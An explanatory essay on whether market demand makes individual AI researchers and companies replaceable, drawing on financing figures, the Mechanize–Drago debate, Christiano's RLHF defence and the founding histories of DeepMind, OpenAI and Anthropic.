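# Market demand for AI and whether one person's or one company's work changes the pace of progress

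## What it means for one contribution to change the pace of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a large industry, and customers and investors fund much of the research that makes AI systems more capable. Several well-funded companies compete to build the best models, with others not far behind. People in and around the field disagree about whether any one researcher, team or company affects when AI reaches a given level of capability, or whether someone else would have reached it at about the same time. The disagreement matters most to those who think advanced AI could do serious harm, because some of the work they might do to reduce the danger also makes AI more useful.

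Capabilities work is research, engineering or product work that makes AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply. Safety work is meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, whatever its side effects on capabilities, so one project can be both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is a familiar example. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of work as parts of AI research and development, and the daily tasks look similar: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Frontier developers are the companies that build models at or near the best available level.

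### From a customer's dollar to a research budget

Downstream demand is what users and businesses will pay for AI abilities. For example, a business might pay one dollar to Anthropic, the frontier developer behind the Claude models, for help with writing software. Business customers bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and they increasingly pay by usage, so their bills grow with the amount of work they give the models. Revenue from downstream demand then leads developers to demand more chips, researchers and ideas.

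Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows roughly where each dollar of the company's revenue went. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this money went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. So at least 27 cents of each dollar of revenue paid for research and development compute, and under 18 cents paid for compute to serve customers. About 10 cents was left as adjusted operating profit, a measure that excludes staff share awards and some other costs.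 The remaining 35 cents or so covered everything else, including cash salaries.

A dollar of revenue is also evidence about future revenue, which probably matters more than the dollar itself. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was still below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that buildout. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

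In the larger part of the financing, Anthropic commits to leasing more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips for five years. A company created for this transaction borrows up to $34.5 billion against the promised payments, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these chips go into service, agrees to absorb part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such backing and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest backed portion. A further $15.2 billion of loans, backed by Google, pays for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

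Expected revenue can therefore pay for far more research than current revenue does. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, less than two-fifths of its $34 billion in costs, according to accounts relayed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Buying too little leads to usage limits and outages for customers, while buying too much reduces the developer's margins.

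Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce better models. Josh You and Lynette Bye call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Companies choose to keep the loop going; the technology doesn't require it. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders make this point about the constant release of new frontier models, which they attribute to market incentives. They contrast this with Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers. Competition puts a company that chooses differently at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic to be telling investors in its listing documents that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not slow the frontier on its own.

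One dollar more or less spent on AI does not necessarily change what gets built. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Those orders stand even if a customer leaves, so any effect on construction has to come through later borrowing and buying. Supply is also limited, so some of any extra dollar goes into higher prices instead of more chips. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI buying heavily in a tight market. How much of the dollar goes into higher prices depends on elasticity,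 the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one per cent.

### The market in late 2026

The five developers with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Developers of freely downloadable models, such as DeepSeek in China, are not too far behind in quality. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was $50 billion that month, some $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market as of August.

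Run rates make a fast-growing company's revenue look larger than it is. Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz still counts as a slowdown. Anthropic cautions investors that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably more than a million, and that the five leading developers together used less than half of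 the computing power in operation worldwide. A rival with money could therefore try to rent some of the large amount of hardware that the leading companies don't use.

Capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

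There is much less data on the number of researchers. Capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers on any plausible count, but the exact ratio depends on how one classifies the many staff whose work serves both purposes. Chan and colleagues list researcher headcount among the neglected measures that companies should track and that outside groups should start to estimate from public sources. AI systems also do a growing share of the work, so headcount is a less reliable measure of effort than it used to be.

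### Whether, how much later, and with what effect

Arguments about individual influence often confuse three questions. Would the work get done without this person? If so, how much later? And would that delay hold up any later progress? Someone can answer yes to the first question and still think the person matters a great deal.

Suppose a researcher at one frontier developer finds a way in March to train a given model with 3% less computing, and a rival working along the same lines would have found it in July. The counterfactual impact of her work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Here the difference is one of timing, since the method would have been found either way. The speed-up from a contribution is how much earlier something arrives because of it. Hers is at most four months, and it could be less, since a colleague might have found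 the same method in April.

For AI as a whole, the speed-up is usually far smaller. If computing power sets the date of the next milestone and grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did through 2025, then needing 3% less computing is equivalent to ln(1/0.97) ÷ ln 4 of a year's growth, or about eight days. A model due at the end of May would arrive about eight days early. By September the rival has the idea too, and the direct saving is then the same with or without her work.

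Some effect may remain, because her employer got slightly more research out of its chips between March and July. Even if research output rose in full proportion to computing, 3% more computing over four months would add just under four days of progress. The true figure is probably lower, since the number of people reading the results did not rise by 3%. The date when AI as a whole reaches the milestone changes only if her employer was going to reach it first.

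Some ideas remove an obstacle that is holding up every developer. Finding such an idea four months early could bring the next milestone forward by the full four months. A striking product might speed up progress even more if it persuades investors to spend money they would otherwise have kept. But chips and related knowledge keep accumulating while an idea is missing. This creates an overhang, a gap between what existing knowledge or hardware would allow and what developers have built. Once someone finds the missing idea, developers can close the gap quickly and make up part of the delay.

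Speed-up is easy to confuse with replication lag, the time between one developer's result and a rival's matching result. If the researcher's employer announces the idea in March and the rival has a working copy in May, the replication lag is two months. The speed-up is still four months, because the rival moved quickly only after learning that the idea could work. Fast copying is therefore weak evidence that the original work made no difference.

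Replaceability is the degree to which others would supply a contribution if its author withheld it. If an engineer takes a job and cuts the cost of running a model by 10%, and the next candidate would have cut it by 8%, her contribution is 80% replaceable and her counterfactual impact is two percentage points. Comparing her work with an unfilled job would wrongly credit her with all ten.

Dividing total progress by the number of researchers to estimate one person's effect is a similar error. If 1,000 researchers produce a year of progress in a year, the average contribution is about nine hours of progress. The marginal contribution is the change in progress when one of them joins or leaves, and it can be quite different. If everyone shares a fixed stock of chips, a departure frees machines for the others, and the loss might be three hours instead of nine. If the person leaving is the only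 one who knows how to rescue a failing training run, the loss might be weeks. The marginal figure is the relevant one for a person choosing a job. It is a poor guide for a company that employs a fifth of the field, since withdrawing 200 people at once may have more than 200 times the effect of withdrawing one.

### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why the speed of AI progress could matter for safety. They discuss research done by AI systems, but their reasoning applies to faster progress from any source. Dangerous abilities might arrive before the defences against them, and safety research could fall behind because its results are harder to measure than gains in capability. Institutions also already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when the technology does. But Chan and colleagues also note that faster progress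 brings the benefits of AI sooner and might push governments to act.

Someone who accepts those worries has to consider that her safety work may also speed up AI capabilities, a side effect called a capabilities externality. Even a small reduction in risk could justify a project that brings dangerous systems forward by an hour, but a project that brings them forward by three months has to achieve a great deal. The same estimate matters when deciding whether to publish a result, join a frontier developer, found a new one or quit. A capabilities researcher who resigns delays progress very little if an equally good replacement starts the following week. Safety researchers can be just as replaceable, and one whose post would have gone to someone equally able should discount her good effects in the same way.

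There are three broad views. The first is that demand is so strong and competitors so numerous that others would soon supply nearly anything one person or company withheld, so individual choices barely affect when AI arrives. The second is that a few people and small groups do change when AI arrives and what form it takes, because they supply scarce ideas or set off investment that would otherwise have come later. The third is that safety work speeds AI up slightly, but the reduction in risk is worth the lost time.

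## The case that demand makes individual work replaceable

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) states the case for replaceability in unusually strong terms. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and training data for automating jobs. They argue that they have no real choice between building AI agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do them, because the agents will be worth far more and so someone will build them. In their view, Mechanize can only decide whether to help build the agents sooner or leave the work to others.

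### The argument step by step

Barnett and colleagues hold that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Each invention needs earlier ones, as the telescope needed ground lenses, and these dependencies form a "tech tree" that nobody designed. Once the prerequisites for a useful invention exist, someone soon makes it, and often several people do so independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each built a jet engine in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The essay's AI example is GPT-4. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

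Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, the number zero and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues take this to mean that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that attempts to restrict a technology fail when the incentive to adopt it is strong. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydropower could largely replace it at a similar cost, but nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five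 years. They don't count human cloning as a real exception, because a country that adopted it would wait decades for any advantage.

AI could bring quick gains in almost every industry. A vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner work faster but still needs a person in every room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Companies and countries that refuse to automate will fall behind those that automate.

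The argument has seven steps, and most of them are empirical:

1. Technologies depend on earlier ones, which limits the order in which they can arrive. (Empirical, and hardly anyone disputes it.)
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon finds any useful technology. (Empirical, but vague until "soon" has a number.)
3. Efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers large, quick advantages and has no close substitute. (Empirical, from history.)
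4. AI that can replace workers offers such advantages and has no close substitute. (Empirical, and partly a forecast.)
5. So if one person or company abstains, others will build it. (An inference from the steps above.)
6. The others will build it at about the same time. (Empirical. It needs evidence of its own.)
7. An earlier arrival is better than a later one, so people should help. (Partly empirical, partly a value judgement.)

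The claim that others will step in is probably stronger for today's AI market than for the essay's historical cases. If a leading developer drops a profitable project, four well-equipped rivals and any newcomer with the money to rent hardware can take it up, and the customers who would have paid for the product still have the money to spend.

### Changing nothing, or causing a short delay

Strong replaceability is the claim that AI would reach a given level on the same date whether or not a particular person or company worked on it. Moderate replaceability is the claim that abstaining would cause a short delay. The two are easy to confuse because both imply that AI arrives anyway.

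Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever anyone puts in its way, which suggests the strong claim. But they also write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and say that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't prevent it. They close the essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change when it happens.

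One of the three has since argued that the date matters a great deal. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that delaying AI by a decade would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Spread evenly over the decade, his estimate comes to roughly 250,000 lives a day, so an engineer who brought the whole process forward by one minute would save about 170 people. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to do harm than good would consider the same minute harmful. On either view, the engineer's work could matter even if someone else would have done it a little later.

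Much of the historical evidence supports the claim that a useful technology arrives eventually, which is weaker than either claim above. *Human agency at stake*, an essay in the debate that followed, agrees with Mechanize that automation is inevitable. Its examples include movable type, which had to be reinvented centuries after it first appeared, and a submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, long before the engines and life support that would have made it useful. These are good examples of technologies converging in the end, but the delays were very long. The similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish have the same weakness as evidence, since 10,000 years leaves room for delays of many centuries.

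The gaps in these cases also measure different things:

| Case | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone filings, 1876 | Same day | Time between independent inventors |
| First runs of the two jet engines, 1937 | About a month | Time between independent inventors |
| Aluminium smelting, 1886 | Less than a year | Time between independent inventors |
| GPT-4 | About two years | Time from sufficient computing power to training |
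| US encryption controls | Under five years | How long the restrictions held |
| Drebbel's submarine | Almost two centuries | Time from invention to use in combat |

Only the gaps between independent inventors bear directly on what happens when one of them drops out. These gaps are short, but the cases are famous partly for that reason, and systematic studies of simultaneous discovery are needed to show how typical they are. The cases also involve a single inventor with a rival already at work. If Hall had given up, Héroult would have had the process within the year. We can't infer from this how long the world would have waited if both had given up, which is closer to what happens when a large company withdraws.

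The GPT-4 case supports the strong claim less strongly than it appears to. If there was enough computing power to train the model in 2020 but training happened in 2022, something other than computing power caused the delay. It might have been a lack of money, engineering or willingness to try, all of which people can supply earlier or later.

### Ideas that someone has to find

AI researchers sometimes apply a narrower version of the argument to their own ideas. If an idea is wrong, publishing it does nothing to speed AI up. If it is right and advanced AI can't work without it, whoever builds advanced AI will have to find it. So publishing seems to make no difference either way.

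This shows that if someone builds advanced AI, someone will find each necessary idea, but only that they will find it by the time they need it. An individual can therefore have the largest effect on timing by finding a necessary idea early, even though someone was bound to find it eventually. Developers might never find the 3% saving described earlier, and going without it would delay them by only about a week, but they are certain to look for a necessary idea and can't finish until they have it. If it is the last missing piece, publishing it a year early could bring advanced AI forward by as much as a year, less whatever time developers would have made up because of the overhang.

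The same premise can be a reason to keep quiet. A researcher who is confident that others will find her idea can wait until they publish it, and then openly do the safety work that depends on it. She loses some time on that work, but she doesn't help anyone build dangerous systems sooner. Whether she should wait depends on how long the wait would be and how much the safety work needs the head start.

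Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that someone would have done it eventually, and that this became more certain as models improved. He names a likely replacement, his OpenAI colleague John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded and whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT. He expects that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good.

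In a reply to the post, Oliver Habryka doubts that the replacement was so certain. He points out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had started its own RLHF programme before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka guesses that he would have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him it was removing an obstacle to selling chatbots. Christiano doubts this because he thinks Schulman wanted to make useful things.

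Whoever is right about Schulman, Habryka correctly points out that the argument holds only if someone else would do the work despite the reasons that made the first person stop. Such people are easy to find when a method is plainly profitable, as RLHF is now, but they were harder to find in 2018, when few people could see any money in it.

### Unused inventions and steered ones

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies in detail to the Mechanize essay. The title compares the essay's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users, so each side in this dispute has a product that fits its argument.

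He accepts that inventions need prerequisites and that several people often make the same one at once, but he denies that invention follows automatically from the prerequisites. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built roads up to sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen made an astronomical calculating machine in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

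These examples are evidence against the sweeping claim that humanity develops the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses. They are weaker evidence against the claim about AI, because several rich companies are competing to sell AI, whereas no such companies were competing to sell carts to Aztec cities.

Drago's complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. If a defender replies that the wheel and the concrete eventually came back, no delay, however long, could count against the theory. The exception for technologies without a decisive advantage creates a similar problem, because a defender can always say that any technology people held back had no such advantage. Both problems go away if the prediction has a date. For example, the prediction "If OpenAI abandons this method, a rival will have it working within six months" could turn out to be wrong.

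The two sides also disagree about energy. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could turn away from nuclear power because good substitutes existed. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments and investors created one by paying for renewable energy before it could compete. So whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on people's choices. He wants people to make a similar choice about AI by investing in systems that help workers compete with full automation, though he admits he can't guarantee it would work. The example is good evidence that large, sustained spending can change which technology wins, but weak evidence that one developer can hold a technology back by declining to build it, since renewable energy grew because people built an alternative.

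Drago also finds it odd that a company that believes full automation is inevitable should be recruiting, since anyone who really believed that, he argues, wouldn't need to do anything. He thinks Mechanize has to recruit because talent is what limits AI progress, and he cites reports that Meta raised its offer to a single researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The recruiting argument counts against strong replaceability, but not against the view that full automation is certain and that it would be good to have it a year sooner, which is roughly what Barnett appears to believe. Meta's offer reflects what the researcher was worth to Meta, and part of that value may have come from keeping him away from its competitors. His effect on the field's overall pace could be much smaller than the offer suggests.

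### If the work would have happened anyway, so would its benefits

People whose safety work also advances capabilities often defend it by saying that those advances would have happened anyway. One commenter on Christiano's post objects that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, so his work "must have been net-neutral". If others would not have developed it, the commenter argues, his work was harmful because it sped up capabilities progress.

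Christiano rejects both halves of the argument. He says that even if the work did speed up capabilities, that would be one downside to weigh against the benefits, and almost everything worth doing has some downside. He answers the charge of neutrality by saying, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." By the commenter's logic, he argues, scaling up language models would also have no effect on when advanced AI arrives, since other people would have scaled them up for other reasons. Christiano thinks that most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly by changing when and how something happens.

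This seems right to me as a description of research, but it rules out strong replaceability as a defence.

If research mainly makes results arrive sooner, then a capabilities externality does harm by making AI capabilities arrive sooner, and a researcher has to count both effects.

Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in January. Under moderate replaceability, a company would otherwise have produced the method in July. Publishing it earlier improves products, which attracts more investment and brings the next dangerous level of capability four days sooner. It also lets safety researchers start studying the method's failures six months sooner. The question is whether that six-month start on one line of research reduces risk by more than the four lost days increase it. Under strong replaceability, the company would have had the method in January anyway, so the team caused neither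 effect. The same assumption has to apply to both effects, so neither the team nor a critic can count one and dismiss the other as inevitable.

The two effects can still differ in how replaceable they are. If the company's version in July would have sold just as well but been cruder and harder to study, the team's commercial effect fades after July, while some of the safety benefit lasts. Christiano similarly argues that early work on RLHF steered developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method, instead of a patchwork with no easy way to change what the model is rewarded for. Such a claim needs evidence about what the replacement would have looked like, and for RLHF that evidence is mostly the judgement of people who were there.

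Habryka adds that people working on RLHF used to argue the opposite about replaceability. As he remembers it, they said their work mattered because it might not otherwise happen. Christiano replies that he never thought so, and that he wanted to do RLHF early to get started on the harder problems that came after it.

A similar inconsistency can arise when the replacement is an AI system. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* concerns research on s-risks, which are outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale. Some people give this research low priority because well-behaved AI systems could do it later. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned to have AI systems do much of their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason should also discount alignment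 research, and one commenter on the post reports doing so.

### Safety work that companies need anyway

Safety work that makes products better is especially replaceable. Customers won't pay much for an assistant that ignores instructions or insults them, so companies have their own reasons to fix those faults. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes technical alignment work as safety that the market supplies, and argues that this work speeds up the commercial and military development of powerful models. If he is right that the market supplies it, one researcher who joins or leaves has little effect on either safety or the pace of AI development, even if the whole field speeds AI up considerably.

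Someone who believes in replaceability therefore can't consistently tell a safety researcher that her commercially useful work is harmless because others would do it, and also credit her with its benefits. She deserves that credit only if she does something that companies would otherwise do later, do worse or not do at all.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, note that alignment work has both commercial and safety value. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Replaceability suggests narrowing this further to risk-reducing work that no company would soon pay for. One candidate from Christiano's post is to train weak models under weak overseers and watch whether they behave well until they can overpower those overseers. No customer needs that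 experiment, so if a researcher drops it, it may not get done for years.

Which work is replaceable changes as products change. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. A project can be hard to replace when it begins and easy to replace three years later, in which case most of its value lies in those three years. Companies also learn what to fix largely from failures that lose them money or customers. If a dangerous failure first appears in a system powerful enough to do serious harm, demand for a solution may come too late.

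## The case that individuals and small groups change the course of AI

The argument from demand works best when customers know what they want and several companies can supply it. For most of the past fifteen years, AI research met neither condition. In 2014 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was recruiting people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. According to Fortune (2025), he remembers that people were afraid to talk to him because the idea was so far outside the mainstream. If he had given up, no rival was ready to take over the project. Some people in the field argue that the few who took AGI seriously then changed both when it will arrive and who will build it.

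### Useful ideas that nobody uses

Christiano defended his RLHF work partly on the grounds that others would soon have done the same thing. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by a London start-up working on AI safety, replies that markets come close to efficiency only when many well-informed people compete hard. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they felt little commercial pressure. A good idea could therefore go unused for years, and a researcher who finds an idea obvious shouldn't assume that everyone else does.

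How much one person speeds up a discovery depends heavily on how many others are searching for it. Suppose each person capable of finding an idea has a 1% chance of finding it in any year. If there are 200 such people, one of them will find it in six months on average. If there are only 20, the average wait is five years. Removing one person lengthens the wait by less than a day in the larger group, but by about three months in the smaller one. If one of the 20 already has the idea and keeps it to herself, the other 19 will take a little over five years on average to find it.

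This assumes that researchers search independently, but they rarely do. They read the same papers and use the same models, so an idea can become obvious to all of them at once. The dispute over Conjecture's main example is about whether that happened.

Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Conjecture says that a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Developers then began training models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture infers that the delay before the technique became widely known slowed progress drastically.

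Christiano replied that the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. He thinks the technique became popular when models became good enough to use it, around the time of Google's large PaLM model in 2022. He also doubts that the idea came from AI Dungeon. He says that anyone who wants a model to solve math problems would try it, and that people inside the leading companies had discussed it many times. He added that neither ChatGPT nor the main coding models of the time depended on training models to reason in steps.

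The dates support Christiano on the delay. AI Dungeon launched in December 2019 and Google researchers published the method in January 2022, so it was known only to a small circle for about two years at most, and for much of that time few models could have made good use of it. His last point now looks weaker. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other leading developers soon did the same. The 32 months between Google's paper and o1 might be a better example for Conjecture than the one it chose, because the basic idea was public the whole time. But earlier models may have been too weak for such training to work.

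Conjecture's second argument is that small gains matter more when they come early. AI capabilities grow roughly exponentially for a while, so a small push near the start should have large effects later. The post illustrates this with a hypothetical graph in which a slight early gain makes the first "lethal" AGI arrive much earlier. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the gain on the graph isn't small, because it puts AI ahead of schedule by a third to a half of the time that remained before the catastrophe.

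Under exponential growth, the time a discovery saves stays constant, even though the difference in capability between histories with and without it keeps growing. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10% saves log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, whether it comes ten years before a milestone or one year before.

Early gains could still save more time if growth itself is speeding up. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capabilities approach infinity at a fixed date. A 10% gain ten years before that date brings it forward by about eleven months, while the same gain one year before brings it forward by about a month. The earlier gain saves more time only because progress is slower then, and the same 10% would otherwise have taken eleven months of ordinary work. In both models, a contribution brings later milestones forward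 by exactly the time it initially saved. Anyone who claims that an early idea had a large effect therefore has to show that it was months ahead of the field.

The real effect is probably smaller than either model implies, because AI also depends on companies building chips, raising money and training people, which takes time no matter what researchers discover. Christiano thinks it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year.

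### Being right before everyone else

A person can also affect the pace of AI by choosing the right direction before others do. In *AMA*, a public question session Christiano held in 2021, someone asked him how his research might turn out to have done harm. One of the last possibilities he listed was that his alignment work might significantly hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, urged him to take such possibilities seriously, since the people who first set out to create AI also meant well. Christiano replied that even if he tried full time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI moved faster.

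Another participant challenged the first half of this. She was apparently Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. She argued that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they are right about some important things that most of the field has wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger group of ordinary researchers. She accepted Christiano's overall conclusion but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other people.

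Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on making language models larger, and this approach produces half of the next decade's progress. Each of the 100 then accounts for 0.5% of the field's progress on average, which is fifty times an equal share. But this advantage lasts only until the rest of the field notices that the approach works. If 2,000 others would have joined within two years anyway, the first 100 brought that progress forward by two years at most.

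Barnes's point came up again in 2026, after Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about preparing for AGI in the near future, encouraged people to persuade their smart friends to switch to AI safety. In a discussion on his page, one commenter defended this kind of recruiting on much the same grounds as Christiano, arguing that safety researchers make up a small share of the people advancing AI but a large share of those making it safer. A critic replied that this might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, but that those two companies account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress and both have close ties to safety researchers. If founding them counts as capabilities work, the critic argued, the safety community did a very significant share of all capabilities work in that period.

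The defender partly agreed, saying that safety-minded people had done little of the field's total work but much of the work done by people who expected AGI, which is how they came to help create the leading companies.

### Who helped to found the leading companies

DeepMind came first, in 2010. Its first funder was the investor Peter Thiel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take seriously the idea of AI far more intelligent than humans, helped introduce the founders to Thiel, according to Alton in *The end is nigh*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested early.

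An introduction can easily get too much credit. Suppose this one raised DeepMind's chance of finding money that year from 70% to 90%, and that DeepMind's existence brought advanced AI forward by a year. The introduction's expected speed-up is then a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but ten weeks would still be a very large effect for so little effort.

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, would have advanced without DeepMind. Google started its own deep learning team in 2011. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in 2012, came from a University of Toronto group that included Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. But without DeepMind, the first well-funded company whose stated aim was AGI would probably have appeared some years later. Google might also have invested less in the ambitious research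 that DeepMind became known for after Google bought it in 2014.

OpenAI followed in December 2015. Alton reports that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. This is only moderately strong evidence, since a founder can't easily know what he would have done without reading a particular writer. Windows Central relays a different account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He says Altman, Sutskever and Elon Musk founded the company because they didn't trust Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with the power AGI would give him. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later and didn't see this himself, but emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describe the same fear. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who didn't already expect AGI would have had little reason to fear Hassabis.

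Market demand doesn't explain OpenAI's founding well. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, gave it $30 million. The argument that others would have done the same work is stronger for what OpenAI built afterwards. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google was soon training large language models. Without OpenAI, someone else would almost certainly have built a model like GPT-3, though perhaps a year or two later. It is less clear whether anyone would have turned it into a product like ChatGPT as quickly, since Google had a profitable search business to protect.

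Anthropic began in 2021, when a group left OpenAI. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in Scene Wiki's *Anthropic*, describes the founders as OpenAI safety researchers who struck out on their own. They had also helped scale up OpenAI's GPT models under Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round of $124 million.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have gone on building larger models there. Founding Anthropic therefore added a competitor more than it added skilled people to the field. The new competitor may have mattered a great deal, because a rival raises its own money, orders its own chips and pressures the others to release models sooner. But some of the money that investors and customers have given Anthropic would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google.

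According to Kokotajlo, distrust of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff then left to form Anthropic. Small groups can have this effect because founding a company doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Conjecture makes the same point about safety groups that advance AI capabilities, and warns that this will happen more often than it should. If ten groups each have a 20% chance of independently deciding that a risky project is worthwhile, there is an 89% chance that at least one will go ahead. The same calculation weakens the case that any particular founder matters, since if one group holds back, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead.

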